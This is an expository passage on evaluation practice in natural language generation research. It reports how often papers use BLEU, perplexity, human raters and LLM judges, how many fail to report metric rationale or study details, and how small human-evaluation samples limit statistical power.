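BLEU is still common. Yang and colleagues used language models to extract information from 14,171 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025, and analyzed 3,334 on text generation. About a quarter of those covered dialogue, where BLEU remained the most frequent automatic metric. In their wider collection, which also covers tasks such as programming, they counted BLEU in 2,384 papers and perplexity in 745.

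Few papers explain what the scores are supposed to measure. Two annotators checked 183 mentions of metrics in 50 of the papers, and agreed that the paper had named the quality being measured in only 21% of these mentions. The figure for BLEU was 12%. One paper said perplexity measured fluency, another said coherence and a third said style.

Technical details are often missing too. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) reviews 110 papers from 2023. BLEU was the most used metric, with 95 uses to perplexity's 32, and 63.6% of the papers that used BLEU gave no implementation details. For 76.9% of all metric uses, the papers gave no reason for choosing the metric.

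Yang and colleagues found that the share of generation papers using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, while the share using LLM judges rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked a judge against human evaluation. Papers with an LLM judge were more likely than others to include human evaluation, so the judges don't seem to be simply replacing people.

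Human evaluations are themselves often hard to interpret. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked 284 papers on generating longer texts, 40 of them about dialogue, for 20 details needed to repeat a study. The median paper reported seven. About half included the instructions for raters, 9% gave statistical measures such as confidence, and none used a power calculation to choose the sample size.

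The median sample in those papers was 170 items. If each item were one independent choice between two models, a study of that size would have about a 74% chance of detecting a 60% preference, but only a 26% chance of detecting a 55% preference. For ratings on a scale, Card and colleagues found that the most common design in 2019, with three workers and 100 items, was usually too small to detect a difference of less than a fifth of the scale.
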